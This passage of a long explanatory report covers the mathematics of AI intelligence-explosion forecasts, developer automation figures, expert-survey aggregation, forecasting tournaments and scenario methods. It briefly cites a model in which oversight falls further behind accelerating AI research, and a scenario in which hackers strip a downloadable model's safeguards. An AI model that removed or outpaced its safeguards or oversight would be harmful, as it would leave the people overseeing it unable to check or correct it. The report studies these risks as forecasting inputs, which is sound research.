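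Each doubling of A takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues' central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε is 0.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, as in the superexponential runs of the AI 2027 model. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that time is 19 months. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if ε is above 0, because doublings all take the same time when ε is 0 and get longer when it is negative.

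Many papers state the same condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) instead defines r as 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions. Both also give r ≈ 1.39 here, but only because β is close to 1. With λ = 2.8 and β = 2.02, the first would still give 1.39, while the second would give 1.78.

Almost nobody believes that AI will become infinitely capable. Chan and colleagues treat the date of infinite progress as the point where the growth model breaks down, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow such growth into an S-curve long before then. The model may still describe much of the rise in capability.

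### Randomly timed ideas

The feedback equation gives one explosion date for each set of inputs. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, an October 2026 preprint, Li, Gao and colleagues replace that date with a probability distribution. They say their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not empirical forecasts of AI.

In their model, progress comes from separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea multiplies A by 1 + h, so h = 0.01 means a 1% improvement and h = 1 means a doubling. The average wait for the next idea is proportional to A^(−ε), so each idea multiplies it by

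q = (1 + h)^(−ε)

If the first wait averages one unit of time, the average waits are 1, q, q² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − q). Each wait follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the variances are 1, q², q⁴ and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − q²). Dividing the standard deviation of the total by its mean gives the coefficient of variation:

CV = √((1 − q)/(1 + q))

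For 1% ideas and ε = 0.39, q is 0.996 and the coefficient is 0.044. For ideas that double capability, q is 0.763 and the coefficient is 0.367. Both agree with the values that Li and colleagues tabulate from the exact distribution:

| Size of each idea | Mean explosion time (months) | CV | p5 (months) | p95 (months) | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% improvement | 16.7 | 0.044 | 15.5 | 17.9 | Almost zero |
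| 10% improvement | 17.0 | 0.136 | 13.4 | 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 0.367 | 9.7 | 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold improvement | 25.2 | 0.649 | 6.9 | 57.0 | 20% |

When ideas are small, there are so many of them that their random delays mostly cancel. As ideas get smaller, the distribution converges on the smooth model's date of 1/(εg), where g is the initial growth rate. Li and colleagues set g to ln(2)/4.5, or 0.154 a month, which gives 16.65 months. The 4.5 months only approximates the doubling time, because growth accelerates even during the first doubling, which takes 3.94 months. If the first doubling is instead fixed at 4.5 months, the date moves to 19.0 months, and another reading of "doubling time" gives 11.5 months. A forecaster who publishes a doubling time for accelerating growth therefore has to define it.

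A forecaster who thinks progress depends on rare breakthroughs should give a much wider range than one who thinks it comes from thousands of small improvements. If ideas vary in size, the range is wider still for the same mean. But nobody has measured h, which Li and colleagues acknowledge has no direct empirical counterpart.

Even when every input is known, the forecast's relative uncertainty stays the same as the explosion approaches. For doubling-sized ideas, the p5 of the remaining time is always 2.1 times the current expected doubling time, and the p95 is 7.1 times. A government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In this illustration the expected doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late for a 95% chance.

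### Why the mean wait is infinite

The table treats ε as known. If it is uncertain, the late tail becomes far longer. In the smooth model, the wait T is 1/(εg), so T exceeds some time t only if ε lies between 0 and 1/(gt). Suppose that, given a positive ε, the forecaster's probability density just above zero is about d. The probability of that narrow interval is its height times its width:

P(T > t) ≈ d/(gt)

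Doubling t halves the width of the interval, so it halves the probability. Li and colleagues prove that the version with random ideas has the same tail.

The mean wait is the area under the curve of P(T > t). If the curve is proportional to 1/t, the area from 10 to 20 years equals the area from 20 to 40, from 40 to 80, and so on without end, so the mean is infinite. The expected shortfall (ES) of the late tail, which is the average of the latest 5% of waits, is also infinite, because the other 95% add only a finite amount to the mean.

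The median is finite because half of the probability is on values of ε above some positive number. The mean of the earliest 5% is also finite, since all those waits lie between zero and p5. As shown in an earlier section, any chance of "never" makes a mean infinite, but here the mean is infinite even though the forecaster assumes the explosion will happen.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution for r that has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, based on an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. In this distribution, there is a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait for an explosion is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than 5 years and a 7% chance of waiting more than 10. Including the 26% chance of no explosion would raise the median to about 27 months and leave the 90th percentile undefined.

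A cutoff on the wait would make the ES finite, but the choice of cutoff would largely determine the result, as with a cap on losses. With these inputs, each doubling of the cutoff adds about 10 years to the 95% ES of the late tail.

This problem affects the explosion date but not every milestone in the model. With the same initial growth rate, a milestone that requires software a thousand times better than today's arrives after 15.5 months if ε is 0.39, after 45 months if ε is 0, and after 19 years if ε is −0.39. An ε just above zero can delay the explosion by centuries while barely changing the date of the thousandfold improvement. Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by forecasting a stated level of capability instead of an explosion.

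### Detecting the acceleration

Li and colleagues also calculate how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. They make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer sees every idea when it arrives, knows the initial rate and knows exactly how fast that rate would rise under acceleration. The observer must decide between the two after a preset number of ideas, with at most a 5% chance of either kind of mistake.

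If each idea is a 1% improvement, the observer needs 130 ideas, which take 6.6 months on average and leave about 10 months before the explosion. If each idea doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but they take 17.3 months and leave only 1.7 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

As ideas get smaller, the number needed grows less than proportionally. Let ℓ be the amount each idea adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate. After n ideas, the logarithm has risen by nℓ, and the evidence from each wait is roughly proportional to the square of that rise. The total evidence therefore grows in proportion to ℓ²n³, so the required n is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). For example, if ℓ is eight times smaller, four times as many ideas are needed.

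A real observer would do worse, because not knowing the initial rate would probably raise the required number of ideas by about 60%, although Li and colleagues haven't proved this. It is also unclear what counts as an idea. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Anyone who counted each manuscript as a discovery would have included those three, as well as many results that were variations on one another.

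### Delay and diverted effort

The feedback equation assumes that better software improves research immediately. In practice, a company has to train, test and deploy a model before the model can help build its successor. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay D, so that the research workforce at time t depends on the software that existed at time t − D. Over the first D months, the workforce depends only on software that already exists, so A can rise by only a finite amount. The same is true of every later period of D months, so a fixed delay of any length prevents infinite growth at a finite date.

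Ord reaches the same result by counting generations of AI. If each generation takes at least a day to build the next, only finitely many can exist by any date, and each adds a finite improvement, so the total improvement is finite. For growth to reach infinity, generation times must shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite total. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero, so his default for when AI helps build better AI is growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

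Such growth can still be very fast. In Li and colleagues' delayed model, with D = 3 months and r = 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Solving their equation numerically with the same initial growth rate gives a thousandfold improvement after about 33 months, compared with 15.5 months without the delay and 45 months under steady exponential growth. The three-month delay more than doubles the time to reach it, so a long-range forecast should treat the delay as an uncertain input too.

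Diverting some of the AI workforce to safety or other work also slows the loop. Diverting a constant share only postpones the explosion. If the share were half, the 16.65 months would be multiplied by 2.6. To turn the explosion into ordinary exponential growth, the diverted share would have to keep rising, reaching 47% when software is ten times better than today's and 85% when it is a thousand times better. Safety research can fail to keep pace even without an explosion, and Li and colleagues construct an example in which oversight still falls further behind.

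### Is the feedback strong enough?

All of these results assume that AI already does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the present, partly automated loop could sustain its own acceleration without any growth in human labour or computing power. Their condition is

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

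Algorithmic efficiency is the software part of effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the last factor at 6.5, which means that 2.7 times as much training computation adds about 6.5 points. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%.

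Nobody has measured that middle factor directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. If AI gave Anthropic's engineers no speed-up at the start of that period and a fourfold speed-up by the end, each point raised productivity by about 9% (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have required a speed-up of more than ninefold. The fourfold figure comes from the engineers' own estimates and is very likely too high. It also overstates the gain in research effort, which depends on computing power as well as labour.

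This is reasonable evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining on average over those 16 points, but weaker evidence about the most recent ones. If the index rose at 15 points a year during the seven months of Anthropic's surveys, the reported speed-up grew by about 14% per point, close to the threshold. The real growth per point is probably lower, because Mythos Preview raised the index by more than that rate implies. Cunningham and colleagues also believe the response is increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

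The 15% threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they cite is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. With research inputs still tripling, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But research inputs may also be growing faster, which would lower r unless efficiency also grew faster. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

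*“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (Dong Jing, 2026), a news report on Chan and colleagues' paper, gives somewhat higher central estimates of r, about 1.2 to 1.9, from three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with full automation and similar returns, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half. The 90% interval, from 0.73 to 2.09, still includes values on both sides of the threshold. A forecaster who accepts it can't dismiss values of ε near zero, which produce the infinite mean.

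### Bottlenecks in the loop

The returns could also fall as AI improves. Research needs computing power for experiments, and much algorithmic progress seems to help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company obtains more computing power. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), however, argues that AI might keep speeding up both experiments and training runs, because better algorithms have historically made them more efficient. Greater efficiency would reduce the computing power needed for a given experiment, but it would not help if the next discovery required a much larger one.

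AI may also improve only part of the process. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can at most double the program's speed by using the chip more fully, so such gains produce a temporary spurt. Cunningham and colleagues also think acceleration is more likely in work with easily checked answers than across all useful abilities, so an explosion in software efficiency wouldn't guarantee an early date for every milestone.

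Companies earn more revenue from more capable AI and can spend it on chips and data, which could ease some of these bottlenecks. That loop is slower, and it depends on construction as well as software. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects.

### What developers measure

The most direct evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies using it for that research. Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. In a separate comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. At OpenAI, coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August.

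These figures show that AI does more of the work, but a forecaster can't convert them into λ, β or r. An agent can run for three days and discover nothing, and a company can automate 26% of its work while the rest still limits its speed. OpenAI's report notes that its computing power grew over the same period, which makes it hard to isolate the contribution of better AI. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported productivity gains of 1.4x to 2x, well below the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported. Both figures depend on people's ability to judge how fast they would have worked without AI.

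Outside researchers can do little to check the companies' figures. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and how much computation they used to train their recent models. They also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, millions of AI systems doing research might achieve much less than their number suggests.

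## How are expert judgements turned into a distribution?

Many inputs to AI forecasting models are themselves judgements, so a forecaster may prefer to ask experts directly when a milestone will arrive. The survey's organiser defines the milestone, asks each expert for several dates or probabilities, fits a curve to each expert's answers, and combines the curves into one distribution. How each step is done affects the tails of the distribution as well as the median, which is usually the only figure given in news reports.

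The research project AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third and compares it with the second. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article from Portfolio, gives results from the fourth.

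| Survey | Respondents | Median date for HLMI | Median date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The early tail moved much less than the medians. Between 2022 and 2023, the median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, but the date by which it was given a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. For full automation, the median moved 22 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, while the 10% date stayed at about 2036 or 2037. Someone preparing for early arrival would have had little reason to change their plans.

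AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. Lifland's median for the automation of coding moved three times in that period.

### Defining the milestone

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. The question on full automation sets the same standard for every occupation. Respondents are told in both questions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so Sarma and colleagues were wrong to read the second question as being about deployment.

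Some respondents may have made the same mistake. Grace and colleagues consider this one possible explanation for the gap between the two medians, but they don't know the cause. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question on full automation comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after one about which occupation will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases first could easily lead respondents to give a later date.

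Respondents do not always give an earlier date for a less demanding milestone. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey on when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The median answer was 2060, according to a comparison of forecasts that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. AI Impacts' respondents gave almost the same date in 2016 and 2022 for a milestone that covered every task. The samples differed, but researchers may not adjust their answers much for a milestone's difficulty.

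### Asking for dates or probabilities

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. It gives the other half three periods and asks for the chance that the milestone arrives within each. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulates the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians:

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
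|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

The typical respondent expected an even chance of HLMI after 20 years when asked to choose the years, and after 40 when asked to choose the probabilities. AI Impacts randomly assigned people to the two versions of the question, so the difference comes from the wording. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, and Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

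Wording can matter even more for very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers are probably less suggestible, but a survey is a much weaker source for a one-in-a-thousand risk than for a median date.

The result also depends on who answers. In 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Only 15% of those invited took part. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but that check can't detect whether people with unusual views within each group were more likely to reply. In the latest survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It analysed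 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

Three answers don't specify a whole distribution, so AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative, and most of its members have a long right tail. The probability density after t years is proportional to

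t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where k controls the curve's shape and θ stretches it over time. The software chooses the k and θ that minimise

Σ [p_i − F(t_i)]²

where p_i is the probability the respondent gave for year t_i, and F(t_i) is the probability on the fitted curve.

This works well for someone who gives 5, 20 and 50 years for the three probabilities. A curve with k ≈ 1.5 and θ ≈ 17 passes almost exactly through the first two points and reaches 90% after about 53 years. But if another respondent gives 5, 20 and 500 years, the best-fitting curve is nearly the same. It implies less than a one-in-a-billion chance of waiting more than 500 years, although the respondent put that chance at 10%.

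Adamczewski found distortions of this kind. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. In the poor fits, the largest error was always at the 10% or 90% point, because a gamma curve can match only two points exactly and squared error penalises a five-point mistake near 99% no more than one near 50%. He prefers flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points. Using them makes little difference to the combined forecast, but it matters when studying the tails of individual forecasts.

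The fitted curve also determines the probabilities for dates beyond the 50 years respondents were asked about. If someone answers 0%, 2% and 10% for full automation within 10, 20 and 50 years, which were the median answers, a gamma curve puts the 50% date about 150 years away and the 90% date more than 300 years away. Adamczewski's recalculation of the published method gives an 80% chance of full automation by 2843, a date that probably reflects the shape of gamma curves more than anyone's opinion. Every gamma curve also approaches 100% eventually, so the method gives no probability to full automation never happening, even when a respondent believes it never will.

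### Combining probabilities

Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of AGI by 2030 and another gives 20%. The simple average is 10.5%. An alternative is the geometric mean of odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p):

pooled odds = √(1/99 × 1/4) ≈ 0.050

pooled probability = 0.050/1.050 ≈ 4.8%

Taking the simple average is equivalent to picking an expert at random and assuming that expert is right. The result is a mixture, like the AI Futures Project's combination of three methods, so an analyst can simulate it by picking an expert at random and then drawing a date from that expert's curve. Any expert who gives early arrival a substantial chance adds to the early tail, no matter how confident the others are that AI will arrive late.

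The geometric mean of the odds gives more weight to confident answers than the simple average does. If the first expert lowers 1% to 0.1%, the simple average falls only from 10.5% to 10.05%, but the geometric mean falls from 4.8% to 1.6%. Adamczewski finds this appealing in theory, since 0.1% is a very different belief from 1%. But he would recommend it only if the extreme answers should be taken at face value, and the experts giving them may just be overconfident.

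Another advantage of the geometric mean is that it handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubles both experts' odds, the pooled odds also double. With simple averaging, the result depends on the order of the steps. Updating each expert's forecast and then averaging gives 17.7%, while averaging first gives 19.0%.

The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't depend on how far the other answers are from it. The table applies all three rules to the answers of 100 invented experts, 60 of whom initially give a 1% chance of AGI by 2030.

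| Rule | Other 40 say 30% | Other 40 say 90% | Other 40 say 30%, and one of the 60 says 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 12.6% | 36.6% | 12.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.3% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A government that saw only the median of 1% would not know that 40 of the 100 experts considered AGI by 2030 very likely. But a few careless or absurd answers can't move the median far, whereas a single expert who is certain can determine the geometric mean regardless of the other 99 answers.

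This last problem is common in practice. In the 2023 survey, many fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in almost any year, so Adamczewski had to replace the extreme values before applying the geometric mean. For HLMI and full automation, he found that the simple average roughly matched a geometric mean taken after raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every one above 90% to 90%. The simple average therefore discards a lot of information about how confident people are.

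In other cases, the method of combining forecasts hardly matters. David Atkinson fitted gamma curves to a small set of AGI forecasts and combined them by the geometric mean of odds. He got a p10 of 2024, a median of 2043 and a p90 of 2104, fairly close to what another method gave.

An analyst can also combine dates rather than probabilities, but averaging them works badly. The median wait for a 50% chance of full automation was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. Even when the answers are sensible, averaging dates can remove both tails and leave a date in the middle that no expert believes. Using the median date limits the effect of enormous numbers and gives the same curve as using the median probability.

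### Uncertainty and disagreement

A combined curve can be wide because each expert is unsure or because confident experts disagree, and the curve alone doesn't show which. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 10 years, but the mean was 18%, and at least 15% of respondents gave it 50% or more. Much of the early tail in the averaged forecast therefore comes from a minority who think early arrival is likely.

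Adamczewski recommends publishing the range of opinions alongside the combined curve. He merged the questions on tasks and occupations and took medians, which gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

The method behind the published figures gives a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. His interval is narrower and starts later, partly because he added the occupation answers and partly because he used the median. For all six milestones he plotted, the median curve started below the average curve and later rose above it, so it put less probability in both tails. He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether it is taken over dates or probabilities. The simple average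 is probably safer for a reader concerned about the tails, since it keeps the views of people at both ends.

Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When asked how far their view of the HLMI date was from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Readers can also mistake a narrow confidence band for agreement. Grace and colleagues point out that the band is narrower in the 2023 chart than in the 2022 one because the larger sample gave a better estimate of the average opinion, not because researchers' predictions had converged.

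### A forecast in two parts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel that tracks the forecasts of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel surveys these groups every month, and its experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists.

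In April and May 2026 the panel considered a demanding version of AGI that must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree that AGI exists before 2100. If they do, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

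It would be a mistake to read 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The unconditional chance by a year t before 2100 is

P(AGI by t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by t, given AGI before 2100)

The unconditional probability of agreed AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or roughly 40%. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, which must be after 2050. If the later half of the conditional probability were spread evenly from 2050 to 2100, that year would be about 2062. The 90th percentile would be after 2100, or not exist, because there is a 20% probability of no agreed AGI this century.

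These calculations are approximate, because the median of a product is generally not the product of the medians. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 100%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 90%, 50% and 48%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' unconditional chances for 2050 are 54%, 40% and 48%, with a median of 48%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median.

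Agreement among panellists gives the question a way to be settled, but it is also not quite the same as AGI, because panellists could agree late or argue about the definition after the capability exists. After criticism from titotal and others, the institute revised an earlier report on this type of question, which had presented predictions of what panellists would say as ordinary probabilities. Someone who is certain that 70% of a panel will choose "rapid progress" expects it to get 70% of the votes, but should put the chance that most of the panel will choose it at 100%.

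### The 2022 tournament

Most surveys collect quick answers from busy people, with no reward for accuracy. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts refined their forecasts over four stages and discussed them in teams. The institute awarded prizes for well-argued explanations.

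The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could not reward accuracy about 2100 within the participants' lifetimes, so it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those whose predictions were closest scored highest. The hope is that predicting a careful group's conclusion requires much the same thinking as answering the question. But the method could also reward people for knowing their colleagues. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which Hadshar notes might reflect a small community whose members often talk to each other.

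One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Another asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game. The medians were:

| Group | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Date of the system with four abilities (90% interval) |
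|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035–2120) |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029–2097) |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 (2029–2100) |

Only five AI experts answered the AGI question. Each group's interval runs from the median of its members' 5th-percentile estimates to the median of their 95th-percentile estimates, so it shows how unsure a typical member was and leaves out most of the disagreement within the group.

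The same people gave quite different answers in a survey soon after the tournament, when they worked alone and had no incentives. Superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, although their median in the tournament was 20.5% for 2050. AI experts gave 20% for 2070, compared with 46% for 2050 in the tournament. Much of the drop may be due to the survey's stricter definition of AGI, which required cheap AI to fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly.

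Superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. If extinction is the only loss in a model and its probability is below 5%, the 95% expected shortfall is proportional to that probability, so the experts' median gives an expected shortfall about eight times the superforecasters'. The best reciprocal scorers in the two groups gave lower medians of 0.088% and 0.24% respectively, but these subgroups had only 16 superforecasters and 5 experts.

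The groups still disagreed after four months of discussion, and nobody will know for decades which was right about 2100. Over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

The Delphi method lets experts learn from each other more anonymously. They answer separately, read one another's reasoning without knowing who wrote it, and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Delphi study in which MIT FutureTech took 272 experts through three rounds in late 2025. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with famous colleagues. But once experts have read the same arguments, their answers are no longer independent, so a narrower spread in the final round is only weak evidence that the group has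 become more accurate.

### Objections to long-range questions

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Nuño Sempere doubts that skill at short-term forecasting carries over to questions about decades. Forecasters improve by making predictions and finding out whether they were right, which takes too long for questions about 2050. They may also learn habits that fail over longer periods, such as expecting little to change. If a pandemic has a 2% chance each year, one occurs every 50 years on average, and until it does, forecasters who say 0% will have a better record than those who say 2%.

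However, Sempere cites a study in which experts did well at forecasting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead, with a Brier score of 0.07. This score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so perfect forecasts score 0 and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Variables that move slowly are probably easier to predict, though, than a technology whose rate of progress keeps changing.

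The choice of forecasters can matter as much as their skill. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong short-term record, and notes that it is much more bullish about AI than the tournament's superforecasters. In January 2023 Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050, while the superforecasters had given 1% and about 21% three months earlier. The groups used different definitions and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but these seem unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference for 2030. An organiser who recruits "good forecasters" can therefore get very different probabilities of early AGI, depending on which ones accept.

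Incentives also stop working for some of the most important outcomes. Nobody can collect a prize after human extinction. A prize for correctly predicting unimaginable wealth is worth little to a winner who already has that wealth, so forecasters have a reason to bet against it. And if a high forecast persuades a government to prevent a disaster, the forecast will look wrong even if it was right when it was made. Organisers could avoid this by asking about the risk if nobody acts, but they couldn't settle the question once somebody had acted. They can also ask forecasters what another group will predict in a year's time, which is similar to reciprocal scoring, but this measures opinion rather than the outcome.

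Vague concepts are another problem. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. One remedy is to ask several precise, overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, but this costs more and bores the forecasters. Sempere also complains that most AI forecasting questions aren't tied to a particular decision. He suggests asking, for example, whether a research programme will succeed or whether a funder will support an organisation again. He has often found that a report containing predictions is more useful than the predictions alone.

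Sempere's most fundamental worry is that no one may have thought of what will actually happen. People who had thought about AI for years failed to foresee large language models, and if every expert gives an outcome zero probability, no rule for combining their probabilities can recover it. Sempere still thinks forecasting "does OK" compared with alternatives such as books, theoretical arguments and deferring to prominent thinkers. He warns against replacing it with scenario planning, which could assume even more about how events will unfold and might give no warning when all of the scenarios are wrong.

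## How are scenarios combined with probabilities?

A scenario is an internally consistent story about how the future might unfold, while a forecast gives the probability of an outcome. *AI 2027* is a scenario, and the AI Futures Project's percentiles for Automated Coder are forecasts. Planners use scenarios because they can show how one event might lead to another, which a probability alone can't.

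A detailed scenario is very unlikely to come true exactly as written. Extra detail can't make a scenario more probable, though it often makes it more convincing. If a scenario contains nine independent predictions, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all nine are right is 0.7⁹, or about 4%.

### Building a set of scenarios

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how many organisations control its development. The Centre, a European research organisation, has also published its method.

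The team began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research. They cut the list to nine by dropping parameters like public backlash, which matter mostly through their effect on other parameters, and parameters like job losses, which mostly follow from others. The nine include whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, whether developers have a reliable way to align advanced AI with their goals, and whether at least 20 countries or regions sign a binding agreement to restrict development.

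The team then used morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of the parameters and removing the inconsistent ones. Nine yes-or-no parameters have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team started with pairs and triplets, because ruling out one pair removes every full combination that contains it. For example, they thought the United States and China would not begin an AI arms race unless AI could automate AI research, which removes 128 combinations. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines, wrote them out year by year and revised them after feedback from 20 outside experts.

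Some scenarios share a beginning but end differently. In The Plateau, a fictional company tries to overcome slowing progress in 2027 with a training run five times larger than any public model's. In one ending, the run falls short of expectations, investment collapses, and AI becomes a cheap and widely available tool. In the other, the run succeeds, a competitor releases a similar model that anyone can download, and hackers remove that model's safeguards and attack businesses and local governments. Policymakers can use the point where the endings diverge to decide in advance what news should change their plans.

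The number of scenarios in which something happens does not show how likely it is. The team left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse because they thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because they considered these futures unlikely. Their arms race scenario originally had one ending, acute conflict, and they added a second, lasting rivalry without war, after experts suggested it. A reader who gave every ending equal weight would have halved their estimate of the chance of war in an arms race because of an editorial change.

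### Cross-impact simulation

Cross-impact balance uses finer judgements than morphological analysis, which either keeps a combination or removes it. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) applies the method to Germany's energy transition, using 15 factors with three possible states each, which makes more than 14 million combinations.

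If z is a scenario and z_i is the state of factor i in it, the score for state l of factor j is

θ_{j,l}(z) = Σ C_{i→j}(z_i, l), summed over all factors i other than j

where C_{i→j}(z_i, l) is the influence of factor i's present state on that state of factor j, from −3 to +3. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in its highest-scoring state, given the states of all the others.

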